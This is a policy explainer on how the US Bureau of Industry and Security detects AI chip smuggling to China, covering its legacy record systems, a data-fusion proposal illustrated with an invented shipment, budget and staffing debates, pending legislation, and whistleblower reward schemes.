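# Modernizing the Data Systems of the US Bureau of Industry and Security to Detect AI Chip Smuggling

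## How BIS polices AI chip exports and what its records show

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send China the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Smugglers still get some of these chips into China, often through a third country. Researchers and members of Congress have argued since 2022 that BIS would detect smuggling sooner if it replaced its old computer systems and combined customs, licensing, shipping and company records, which are now kept separately. Others would spend the money first on agents, informants or technology that tracks the chips. Much of the argument depends on what BIS can detect today and what keeps it from detecting more.

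### The agency and the chip controls

BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Of these, 218 were in Export Administration, which reviews license applications and writes the rules, and 247 were in Export Enforcement, which investigates. BIS has broad legal powers for an agency of its size, including the power to subpoena records, inspect a company's books, run undercover operations and make arrests. It can also fine a violator $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a majority staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

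An export license is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter makes the initial judgment of whether a sale needs one, based on the item, the country, the buyer and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) reports that the agency processed 38,398 applications in fiscal 2023, approving 85.5 percent, denying 1.5 percent and returning the rest without a decision. Goods exported under a BIS license that year were worth $8.4 billion, or 0.4 percent of US exports. Another 0.9 percent went under license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a license. For all other exports, BIS has no license file and at most the exporter's statement that the sale did not need a license.

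The Entity List names foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply, and BIS often refuses those licenses. The list had more than 2,800 entries in February 2024. If a smuggler registers a company under a new name, that company has a clean record until someone connects it to the old one.

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed the first broad controls on exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology. BIS has changed the rules often since. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 records that in 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip that exporters had been able to sell to China without a license. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case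 review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

The license rules for third countries have the most effect on what BIS's records contain. A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a license for advanced chips wherever it takes delivery. Buyers in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without such a parent generally did not need one until November 2026, when BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to those countries, Indonesia and Brazil. For four years, then, a seller who accepted that a buyer was local had no reason to submit a license application for BIS to review.

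### One diversion, record by record

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or country other than the declared or permitted one. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. Super Micro, a California manufacturer, built the servers. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, its general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Fortune (2026) reported that the servers held Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips and that prosecutors had not accused the company. The allegations describe the alleged route in enough detail to show which records each stage leaves behind.

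In the first stage, the buyer places an order. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1" in the indictment, to place purchase orders with Super Micro, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The buyer and seller keep the purchase order and invoice. BIS can request or subpoena them, but someone there must first have a reason to. If the seller applies for a license, the application gives BIS the buyer's name and the intended use. If the seller believes the sale needs no license, BIS gets no record at this stage.

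The servers were typically assembled in the United States, shipped to the manufacturer's plant in Taiwan and then delivered to Company-1, according to CFO Dive's summary of the Justice Department's account. When the servers leave the United States, the exporter files the shipment's details in the Automated Export System (AES), including the goods, their destination and either a license or a claim that none is needed. US customs holds that filing, and BIS can search it. It is the best routine record BIS gets, but in a case like this one it may show only a manufacturer supplying its own plant.

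The leg from Taiwan to Southeast Asia starts outside the United States, so no one files an export record for it in AES. Taiwanese customs holds an export declaration, and the receiving country holds an import declaration. BIS has to get these from those governments or from a data vendor.

If the buyer is a shell company, its home country's registry will have registration papers listing its directors and address, which BIS can read if the registry is open. BIS can also check the buyer's name against its own lists and its Bona Fides Information Reports, in which its analysts assess how risky a foreign party is. A firm set up recently to smuggle chips will probably not appear in those lists or reports.

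The last leg of the shipment breaks the law most plainly and leaves BIS the fewest records. Prosecutors say the conspirators had the servers repackaged and sent on to China in unmarked boxes, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A freight company may have a waybill and Chinese customs may have an import record, but either may be false. BIS sees these records only if an investigator, an informant or a foreign government obtains them.

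### End-use checks

BIS has one way to test the paperwork against the goods. An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer, before or after shipment, to confirm who has the goods and what they are doing with them. Analysts choose the target from shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports. An export control officer, a BIS employee posted abroad, usually makes the visit and recommends one of three ratings, which the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) defines:

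- *Favorable*: the buyer is using the item as the license and the regulations allow.
- *Unfavorable*: there are signs of a violation, such as diversion.
- *Unverified*: the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer would not cooperate or the officer could not find the business.

BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in June 2024 that about a quarter of checks end in one of the two bad ratings. At that time it had 11 export control officers in nine countries. Where no officer covered a country, BIS sent two agents to make 25 to 30 checks in a week, but it could do this only every two or three years. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before the goods shipped. Coverage is thin even where the risk is high. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's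 Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS verified 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024.

Inspectors can also be deceived during a visit. The Super Micro defendants and their associates allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas so that inspectors would believe the real servers were still in Southeast Asia. They also allegedly prepared for a Commerce Department verification in December 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). If inspectors had mistaken the replicas for the real servers, BIS would have filed an incorrect favorable rating, and better software would still have retrieved it.

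### The systems and their limits

Four systems hold most of the records that a BIS analyst would want to compare.

| System | Who runs it | What it holds | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | US customs, within its Automated Commercial Environment | Exporters' filings on shipments leaving the country | In use |
| CUESS | BIS | License applications; unclassified | In use in June 2025 |
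| USXPORTS | Defense Department | Applications that BIS refers to other agencies; classified | In use in June 2025 |
| IMS-R | BIS | Investigation files and end-use checks | In use in June 2026; BIS plans to overhaul it |

AES depends on the information exporters enter. In fiscal 2023, BIS and customs added an automatic check on filings marked "No License Required", the category that would include a diverted shipment to a supposed local buyer. Even accurate filings are hard to link to other data because IMS-R cannot merge data from several sources. BIS specialists were still comparing export data from different systems by hand when the inspector general reported in May 2026.

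The closest public look at CUESS and IMS-R comes from August 2024, when BIS demonstrated them to the subcommittee's staff. The staff were checking for faults that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had heard about in interviews in 2022, and concluded that all of them remained. In LOA, the part of CUESS that licensing officers use, a user could search for only one company at a time. Some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company recorded as "Incorporated". This is a serious fault because BIS's targets change their names on purpose. The system also often failed to export all its results to a spreadsheet, so several analysts would run overlapping searches and combine the results to get one complete answer.

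IMS-R could not search the text inside documents, so staff had to open each file to find out what it said. They might therefore not notice that the same address appeared in two investigations. They also had to upload documents one at a time and spent hours converting Excel files, which the system did not accept.

BIS told the subcommittee's staff that its core systems dated from 2006 and had changed little. That is not quite accurate for LOA, which BIS built after 2010. BIS's reason for building LOA explains much of why the records are still separate.

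### Why the single licensing system failed

The government tried to put the agencies on one licensing system. Under an export control reform that began in August 2009, a committee of the National Security Council told BIS and the State Department to move their licensing to USXPORTS, which the Defense Department already had. BIS started in 2010. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Full Transition to the Nation's Single Export Licensing System Is Uncertain* (2016) found that BIS still had not fully moved after more than five years and nearly $2.6 million.

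The auditors blamed poor coordination between BIS and its partner on the project, the Defense Department's Defense Technology Security Administration. The two disagreed about the data formats for synchronizing their systems, had too little control over requests for changes, and committed too few resources. BIS gave inconsistent feedback during development, and the two agencies did not coordinate their testing properly. When BIS finally tested USXPORTS from end to end, it found numerous problems and decided that the system could not support its internal work. Neither agency fixed enough of these problems, and BIS ended up using LOA, which it had built inside CUESS as a backup. A connecting program passed applications to USXPORTS so that other agencies could review them.

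The project involved a small sum and a fairly ordinary technical task. It failed because two agencies shared a system and neither was accountable for the result, so the auditors asked for a joint project team with shared accountability next time. Any plan to combine BIS's records with those of customs or the intelligence agencies would face the same problem with more parties involved.

Nine years later, GAO found the same arrangement. In June 2025, BIS still processed applications in CUESS, which is unclassified, and used the classified USXPORTS only to refer them to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. It kept its Bona Fides Information Reports on a separate classified website that few people in the other departments could open. Energy Department officials said they did not always know that a report on a buyer existed. Some reviewers recommended that BIS deny an application just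 to trigger the formal dispute process, because more information came out there. BIS acknowledged that no single system held everything the reviewers needed.

The State Department has since expanded USXPORTS with a public website, USXPORTS.gov, where companies can follow their applications for defense exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Unified Portal Launched for Defense Export License Applications*. In June 2026, BIS was still only planning a general overhaul of its systems.

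### Money and staff

The subcommittee's staff put much of the blame on Congress. They wrote that BIS's budget for core export control work, adjusted for inflation, had been essentially flat since 2010, while its licensing workload had doubled between 2012 and 2023 to more than 40,000 applications a year. The whole agency had $191 million at the time. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

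GAO, by contrast, found that BIS funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million, or by 52 percent after inflation. Part of the difference comes from what each source counted. GAO started three years later and included the whole agency, with a new office that protects US communications technology from foreign adversaries and has little to do with export controls. That office took 104 of the 182 positions BIS gained. "Flat" does describe staffing at Export Administration, which handles licensing and went from 217 positions to 218, while the applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. But Export Enforcement, which pursues smugglers, grew from 171 positions to 247.

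The subcommittee's staff attributed BIS's problems only partly to funding. They also faulted the bureau for leaving chip companies to design their own compliance programs, and found that it had reviewed only four such programs at semiconductor-related companies between fiscal 2022 and May 2024.

BIS officials told the staff in August 2024 that modernizing the agency's computer systems, including hiring more IT staff, would cost $25 million a year for four years, or $100 million at once. The estimate came from the agency that would receive the money, and the staff report gives no breakdown. GAO's review of BIS's workforce planning gives some reason to want one. GAO found that BIS had last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, for the years 2018 to 2022, and that its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after fiscal 2017. Officials could not say what had happened to the plan because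 the employees who worked on it had left. BIS produced a new assessment of its staffing needs in March 2024, but when GAO asked for the analysis behind it, the material BIS sent did not include the model. The Commerce Department agreed to write a long-term plan and to work with the other departments on giving reviewers access to all the relevant information on each application.

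## The case for combining the data

The 2022 CSIS report *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, by Gregory Allen, Emily Benson and William Reinsch, put the cost of new systems at $25 million a year, the same figure BIS officials later gave. The three interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former officials at BIS and other agencies, executives at companies that BIS regulates, and technology experts. Nearly all of them were worried about BIS's technology. The report deals mostly with Russia's war in Ukraine, because the controls on AI chips were too new to have produced much data, but it makes the same argument about China.

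### What CSIS argued

The main argument for combining the data is speed. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company within days, while BIS may take years to expose it, if it ever does. Putting a company on the Entity List takes weeks or months of research, and BIS had only a few analysts for that work. Once BIS lists the company, its owners can set up another. Exporters cannot make up for the delay by spending more on compliance, because they mostly check their customers against BIS's lists.

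To find these companies sooner, CSIS wanted BIS to use three kinds of data together:

- *Commerce Department data.* The main trade database held tens of billions of records, but interviewees said it was so unreliable that the same search could return different results when run twice. It also covered only goods leaving the United States.
- *Data from other agencies.* Officials elsewhere in government, including the intelligence agencies, said BIS's old systems made it hard to share information in either direction.
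- *Open or purchased data.* This includes company registries, court filings, ship ownership records and foreign customs data. CSIS thought BIS was arguably weakest here. Officials asked it not to name the sources BIS used, because smuggling networks change their behavior when they find out.

BIS analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Microsoft Excel. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. CSIS wanted to reverse those proportions, and predicted that fairly modest spending could make analysts five to ten times as productive.

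CSIS cites no trial to support that estimate, and the interviewee's figure would justify only the bottom of the range. Suppose a case takes ten hours, eight to find the data and two to analyze it. If new software cut the search to half an hour, the analyst would spend 80 percent of the time on analysis, as CSIS wanted, and would finish cases four times as fast. Even if the search were instant, the two hours of analysis would limit the gain to fivefold. A tenfold gain would also require halving the analysis time.

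CSIS disclosed that Schmidt Futures and Accrete AI, which sells AI software, helped fund the report. The funding is little reason to doubt what CSIS wrote about BIS's old systems, since Senate staff found the same faults in 2024. It is a stronger reason for caution about the productivity estimate, which nobody has checked.

### One invented shipment, step by step

CSIS's proposal depends on data fusion, which means joining records from separate sources so analysts can search and compare them together. The example below uses invented companies, people and numbers to show how this could work.

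In February 2026, a Texas manufacturer sells 64 AI servers worth $19 million to Pelanta Data, a company in Malaysia. Pelanta says it has no Chinese parent, so under the rules at the time the seller does not apply for a license.

BIS's system first collects the manufacturer's AES filing, which lists Pelanta as the buyer. It also gets Pelanta's entry in the Malaysian company register from a data vendor. The entry shows that the firm is four months old and has one director, Daniel Lee. The system already has an old BIS investigation file on Northquay Technology, a Hong Kong company on the Entity List.

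Next, the software puts the records in a common format, with names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers in matching fields. The investigation file is a scanned document, so the software has to extract its text. It also has to convert dates, because the register puts the day first and the AES filing puts the month first.

The third step is entity resolution, which means working out whether differently named people or companies in different records are the same or connected. The Northquay file mentions a "D. Lee" with the same phone number as Pelanta's director and the same birth date, but with the day and month swapped. CSIS gives swapped birth dates as an example of what software can catch and people tend to miss.

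A rough calculation shows why the extra details matter. Say the odds that two randomly chosen records describe the same person are one to a million. If a matching name is 1,000 times as likely when the person is the same, the odds improve to one to 1,000, so a match on the name alone would nearly always be wrong. If the matching birth date is 10,000 times as likely, the odds become ten to one in favor. If the shared phone number is 100 times as likely, they reach 1,000 to one. (This treats the three clues as independent, which real clues often are not.)

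The software then adds the match to a knowledge graph, a database that stores people, companies and shipments as points, and the relationships between them as links. The shipment is linked to Pelanta, Pelanta to Lee, and Lee to Northquay. An analyst can search for every recent buyer of advanced chips that is within two links of a company on the Entity List, and Pelanta will come up. With spreadsheets, the analyst would have had to suspect Pelanta already to find the connection.

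The system then scores the risk. In this example, a buyer gets 30 points for being less than a year old and 40 for a tie to a listed company. It gets another 20 if goods of about the same weight leave its country for China or Hong Kong within 90 days. The system sends an alert at 70 points, which Pelanta reaches as soon as the manufacturer files in AES.

The alert goes to an analyst, who decides what it means. Lee may have left Northquay years before BIS listed it, in which case the sale may be innocent. If the sale still looks suspicious, BIS can try to have the servers held before they leave, or send an officer to Malaysia to look for them. CSIS notes that companies that sell this kind of software generally flag suspicious activity and leave the government to decide whether anyone has broken the rules.

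At every step, the system records where each link came from, when BIS obtained the record and which rule produced the alert. BIS needs this evidence trail to put Pelanta on the Entity List or take someone to court, because a risk score would not be enough.

The method works here because the smugglers reused a person and a phone number. If they had hired a director with no history and bought him a new phone, Pelanta would score only 30 when the servers left Texas. In March, 64 crates weighing as much as the servers leave Malaysia for Hong Kong, labelled as office equipment. If BIS could get the Malaysian export record, the score would rise to 50, still too low for an alert. BIS could lower the threshold to 50, but then its analysts would also have to look into honest new companies that happened to ship something of similar weight.

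If the same sale happened today, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would usually have an application to add to the graph beforehand, because its November 2026 rule covers Malaysia. The rule exempts US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries if they meet certain reporting requirements. Smugglers could respond to the rule by buying through a country it does not cover.

### The $44.6 million estimate

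CSIS recommended an extra $44.6 million a year for BIS:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Technology, data and analysts | $25.0 million |
| 48 enforcement positions | $18.4 million |
| Secure space for classified work | $1.2 million |
| Total | $44.6 million |

The $25 million would run for five years and pay for data sets, a platform to combine them, specialists such as data scientists, and training. CSIS based the figure on conversations with government officials and technology companies about comparable systems at other agencies. CSIS does not say how much would go to each purpose.

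The enforcement positions would cost about $383,000 each. CSIS included them because BIS's analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than its agents could inspect, and better software would identify even more. One interviewee thought that even 500 investigators in the United States would have too much work. Enforcement staff and their workspace would receive 44 percent of the money in CSIS's proposal, the best-known one for better technology. Later proposals have mostly kept the $25 million and left out the enforcement funding.

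### Later arguments for better data

In *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy think tank, went further than CSIS and argued that BIS needed better technology more than anything else. It wanted BIS to use machine learning and purchased data to process license requests and detect anomalies in supply chains in real time. FAI expected the work to grow, citing forecasts that exports of controlled AI chips would more than triple in three years. But the paper's description of agents working with Google and giant spreadsheets matches CSIS's from 2022, and it doesn't test what new tools would achieve. It also mentions that BIS had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff, recently up from one, a shortage that translation software or a few more hires would ease.

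The picture of BIS relying on Google and Excel was somewhat out of date by 2025. Matt Borman, who had just left BIS after more than two decades, said the agency had made a "significant step up" in its use of advanced analytics under President Biden but still needed much more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. During George W. Bush's second term, BIS had begun to develop real expertise on which licensed goods left the United States. That mattered because companies use only about half of the licenses BIS approves. Borman said the next big advance would be to know what leaves third countries and where it goes.

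This is probably the most useful of the proposals for detecting chip smuggling. In the invented example, the Malaysian export record is the only sign of diversion left after the smugglers hide the other evidence, and no upgrade to BIS's own systems would produce it. Borman, now a trade lawyer and CSIS adviser, added that BIS needs enough people to combine the information. Experienced staff had been leaving that year.

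The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, tested a narrower use of AI in 2026. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, it asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, sample questions about which export control category an item belongs to. BIS staff often make this classification, which helps determine whether an export needs a license. The model could look up federal regulations but had no other special tools.

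The results were promising. The model identified a board carrying Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI chips from a picture alone. It recognized a controlled chipmaking machine even though the researcher had mistyped its model number. It also combined rules from different parts of the regulations and converted units correctly.

IAPS cautioned that it had asked only a few questions and judged the answers qualitatively, so it had no error rate to report. Some questions contained hints, such as measurements that matched the thresholds in the rules, while real applications come with datasheets, letters and much irrelevant detail. No errors are acceptable, and checking an answer takes a person as long as classifying the item from scratch. The model would therefore save time only if it were at least as reliable as a licensing officer. IAPS recommended that BIS run a pilot to find out whether it is.

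Even a perfect classifier would do little to expose a smuggler directly. BIS already knows how to classify the common AI servers, and Pelanta's seller could have classified them correctly and still sent them to a front company. The classifier would help indirectly, by giving licensing officers more time for other work and BIS some practice with AI.

### What BIS asked for in fiscal 2025

BIS made its own, much smaller proposal in 2024. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* included $3.5 million for "BIS System Modernization", to begin replacing IMS-R and SNAP-R, the website where exporters submit license applications. In the first year BIS planned to set up a design team, work out what users needed and define a more integrated data structure, and a finished system was some years away.

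Elsewhere in the request, BIS proposed to cut $5.25 million from its contracts for IT and telecommunications. The cut would have delayed further improvements to CUESS, including to its search functions, which Senate staff criticized later that year along with other faults. Together the two items would have left BIS with $1.75 million less for its systems. BIS seems to have proposed the cut to offset inflation. The request added $18.2 million for rising pay, rent and other costs, and cut exactly that amount across the agency.

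BIS requested the money for data fusion separately. For $4 million, it expected to get more than 250 detailed studies of companies or industries and more than 450 automated triggers. One trigger could alert analysts when shipments of AI chips to a country with a high risk of diversion rose sharply. BIS also planned to work with the National Security Agency and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, to automatically screen every foreign party on a license application against intelligence records. It said a search for companies of interest and their shipments took 59 hours on average, and that the new tools would cut this to about two. The two-hour figure is a forecast, like CSIS's estimate. If it is right, and searching does take up 80 percent of the time spent on a case, the whole case would go about 4.4 times as fast.

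It is unclear whether Congress funded either increase or whether BIS made the cut. A single appropriation for BIS's operations covers all of these items, so the agency's total budget does not show how much went to each. IMS-R, at least, was still in use in June 2026.

### The BIS IT Modernization Act

Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, has been trying to pass a modernization law since June 2024. He first proposed it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36* (2024). That August he introduced nearly the same text as a separate bill, H.R. 9247, the *Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2024). That bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Crow and Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, brought it back in August 2025 as H.R. 4920, the *BIS IT Modernization Act* (2025). Most recently, Crow offered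 it for the next defense bill, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026).

| Version | Date | BIS must modernize through | Years with $25 million authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense bill amendment | June 2024 | Fiscal 2029 | 2025–2028 |
| H.R. 9247 | August 2024 | Fiscal 2029 | 2025–2028 |
| H.R. 4920, as introduced | August 2025 | Fiscal 2030 | 2026–2029 |
| Defense bill amendment | June 2026 | Fiscal 2030 | 2026–2029, from BIS's own funds |

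All four versions require only that the head of BIS modernize the agency's computer systems, provided Congress supplies the money. The details are recommendations, introduced by "should" rather than "shall". BIS should replace its main systems with a unified one, adopt data fusion, buy commercial data, share data with industry, other agencies and foreign partners, and reassess how many staff it needs. BIS could therefore comply by replacing one or two old programs without combining any records.

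H.R. 4920 also gives Congress little means of checking on BIS. It defines the "appropriate congressional committees" but never uses the term again, and it does not require BIS to report to them. In the announcement, *Kean, Crow Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Block Adversaries* (2025), Crow said the bill would make it harder for technologies like chips to reach America's adversaries. The bill does not mention chips, but it encourages BIS to look for shell companies and evasive trade patterns.

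The funding is also uncertain. These texts only authorize $25 million a year, which permits Congress to spend up to that amount. Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriation, so BIS might get nothing even if one of the texts passed. The June 2026 amendment is weaker still, because it takes the $25 million from "the funds appropriated for" BIS. Unless Congress also raised the agency's budget, BIS would have to pay for its new systems by spending less on something else, possibly agents.

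In its cost estimate, *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected that BIS would spend $99 million of the authorized $100 million by 2031 if Congress appropriated it all. CBO took the $100 million as given and estimated how quickly BIS would spend it, without assessing whether it was the right amount. CSIS, Crow and BIS officials all used $25 million a year, but the later figures may repeat the first.

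H.R. 4920 has got further than its predecessor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 39 votes to 5 on April 22, 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In July the bill tracker Modern Action still listed that as the latest step, and there is no sign of a full House vote since. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but it is unclear whether the bill included Crow's amendment. Neither text appears to have become law by early December 2026. H.R. 4920 will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

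## The case for putting agents, informants and chip tracking first

BIS's leaders have asked Congress for hundreds of millions of dollars since 2025, nearly all of it to hire people. Others want to pay informants, check where chips are after their sale, or borrow analysts from the intelligence agencies. Few of them object to better data systems, and several also want them, but each proposal addresses a problem that better data systems would not solve.

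### More agents

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). If he is right, software that finds more suspicious buyers will mostly add to the backlog.

In its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that its field agents had an average of 23 cases each (elsewhere in the document, 26 cases and 19 leads). Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations usually have 6 to 10. BIS asked for 193 more agents to bring its average into that range. It already had about 150 criminal investigators, who would have about 3,450 cases at 23 each. Dividing those cases among 343 agents gives about 10 each, so the new agents would only just bring BIS to the top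 of the range, and only if the number of cases stopped growing.

BIS wants a much bigger increase for fiscal 2027. Kessler asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. The number of enforcement officials posted overseas would rise from 25 to 65. Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would make it a little over twice its present size. GAO found that BIS had no current long-term workforce plan, which is a reason to ask how it arrived at 669 positions.

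Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the agents would pay for themselves, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) quotes him as telling Congress that agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually".

Results from the most recent full year support him. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress that his unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. That is 3.2 times its cost. In fiscal 2024, however, it brought in roughly $30 million from the same categories, about a third of the unit's cost.

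The swing comes from a few large cases. BIS imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, and $252 million of that came from one settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. BIS could collect from Applied Materials because it is a large American company, whereas a shell company in Malaysia can close before BIS fines it. Fines are therefore a poor measure of whether agents who catch chip smugglers are worth their cost. The agents may well be, because they can seize servers and help send people to prison.

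Peters also asked Congress to consider higher maximum fines. The limit is now about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Raising the fixed amount would change little for sales of expensive AI servers. The maximum fine for the invented $19 million sale to Pelanta Data, for example, is already $38 million.

Peters and the outside supporters of the request want better technology as well as more agents. Peters listed "advanced analytics" among his priorities, alongside hiring. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to fund the 2027 request in full and said BIS needed more officers and modern technical infrastructure. CSIS's earlier plan for better technology also included 48 enforcement positions.

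### How much of the money is for data systems

Congress has given BIS less than it asked for:

| Fiscal year | BIS request | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million (draft) | Not settled |

House appropriators proposed the full amount BIS requested for fiscal 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Senate appropriators approved an increase of only $20 million, according to the same outlet's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). President Trump signed the final law on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law gave BIS $44 million more than the year before, about two-fifths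 of the increase it had requested.

None of the requested $112 million increase was for data systems. BIS wanted $106 million for 226 enforcement positions and $6 million for 19 engineers and other technical staff. It did not repeat its request from a year earlier for $3.5 million to modernize systems. BIS's regular budget presumably pays to keep the existing systems running, but the request doesn't show how much that costs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Departmental Management FY 2026 Congressional Submission* (2025) separately lists a modernization of BIS's network, funded from expiring balances.

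BIS is seeking $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Law firms disagree about whether 1,077 is the total or the number of new positions. It can't be the number of new positions, although Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* treats it that way. Kessler's figures include 370 new positions in enforcement and 38 for engineers and technical experts, and BIS wants another 40 for investigations that can lead to tariffs, which makes 448. Subtracting those from 1,077 leaves 629, which is close to BIS's recent size.

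The same breakdown shows how little could be for data systems. BIS wants $215 million more than in 2026:

| Purpose | Increase |
|---|---|
| 290 agents and 23 support staff | $152 million |
| 57 positions to generate leads and support prosecutions | About $27 million |
| 38 engineers and technical experts | $12 million |
| Tariff investigations | $20 million |
| Remainder | About $4 million |

The enforcement increase has $27 million left after the agents and support staff. That comes to about $475,000 a position, so it might cover some software or purchased data. But Kessler mentioned neither, and the 2027 U.S. Government budget describes the increase as money for special agents and tariff investigations. If the whole remainder went to data systems, it would cover about a sixth of the $25 million a year that BIS officials said modernization would cost.

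Congress hasn't settled the 2027 figure. The House Appropriations Committee included all $450 million in *H. R. 8845* (2026), which it approved 32 to 28, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate committee's November draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), would provide $414.2 million. The BIS paragraph in each bill sets aside nothing for data systems, although committees can add instructions in the reports that accompany their bills.

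BIS is operating on stopgap funding that runs until December 11 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). House Republicans have proposed another stopgap through March 31 (Brumidi Group, *Appropriations Update*, 2026). Stopgaps generally hold agencies near the previous year's spending, so BIS may have to wait until spring or later to start most of the hiring.

### Paying informants

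A salesperson, freight clerk or warehouse worker may know about a diversion that was never truthfully recorded. In the Super Micro case, anyone who helped carry the alleged replicas into the warehouses could have given BIS information that it could not get from its databases.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist recommended rewards for people like this in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They based this on press reports and other public evidence, and had to judge how much smuggling goes unreported.

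The range is so wide that any enforcement program would be hard to evaluate. If BIS stopped 5,000 chips in a year, that could be a third of the trade or one or two percent of it. Even the low estimate would mean that a lot of chips got past BIS and that many people probably knew something about them.

Grunewald and Fist made six recommendations, including rewards for whistleblowers, checks on where chips are, and more resources for BIS, so they don't treat informants as a substitute for the agency's other work.

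BIS can already pay informants. Its appropriation covers "awards of compensation to informers", and the 2027 bills in both chambers keep those words. One of the laws behind that phrase allows awards only when Congress has specifically funded them. But an insider deciding whether to risk a job, or worse, has little idea what a tip would earn. In July 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal to urge BIS to set up a reward program for reports of illegal AI chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

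The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would write such a program into law. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. In that version, an informant whose tip led to a large enough fine would get 10 to 30 percent of what the government collected. Fines would also pay for the program, and the bill would protect whistleblowers against retaliation. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026. Like the BIS IT Modernization Act, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

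Tying awards to fines keeps the program cheap, but it gives the strongest incentive to employees of big companies that can pay them. A warehouse worker who exposed a shell company might get nothing, because BIS might never collect a fine. A fixed reward for each server recovered would probably work better for tips about smugglers abroad.

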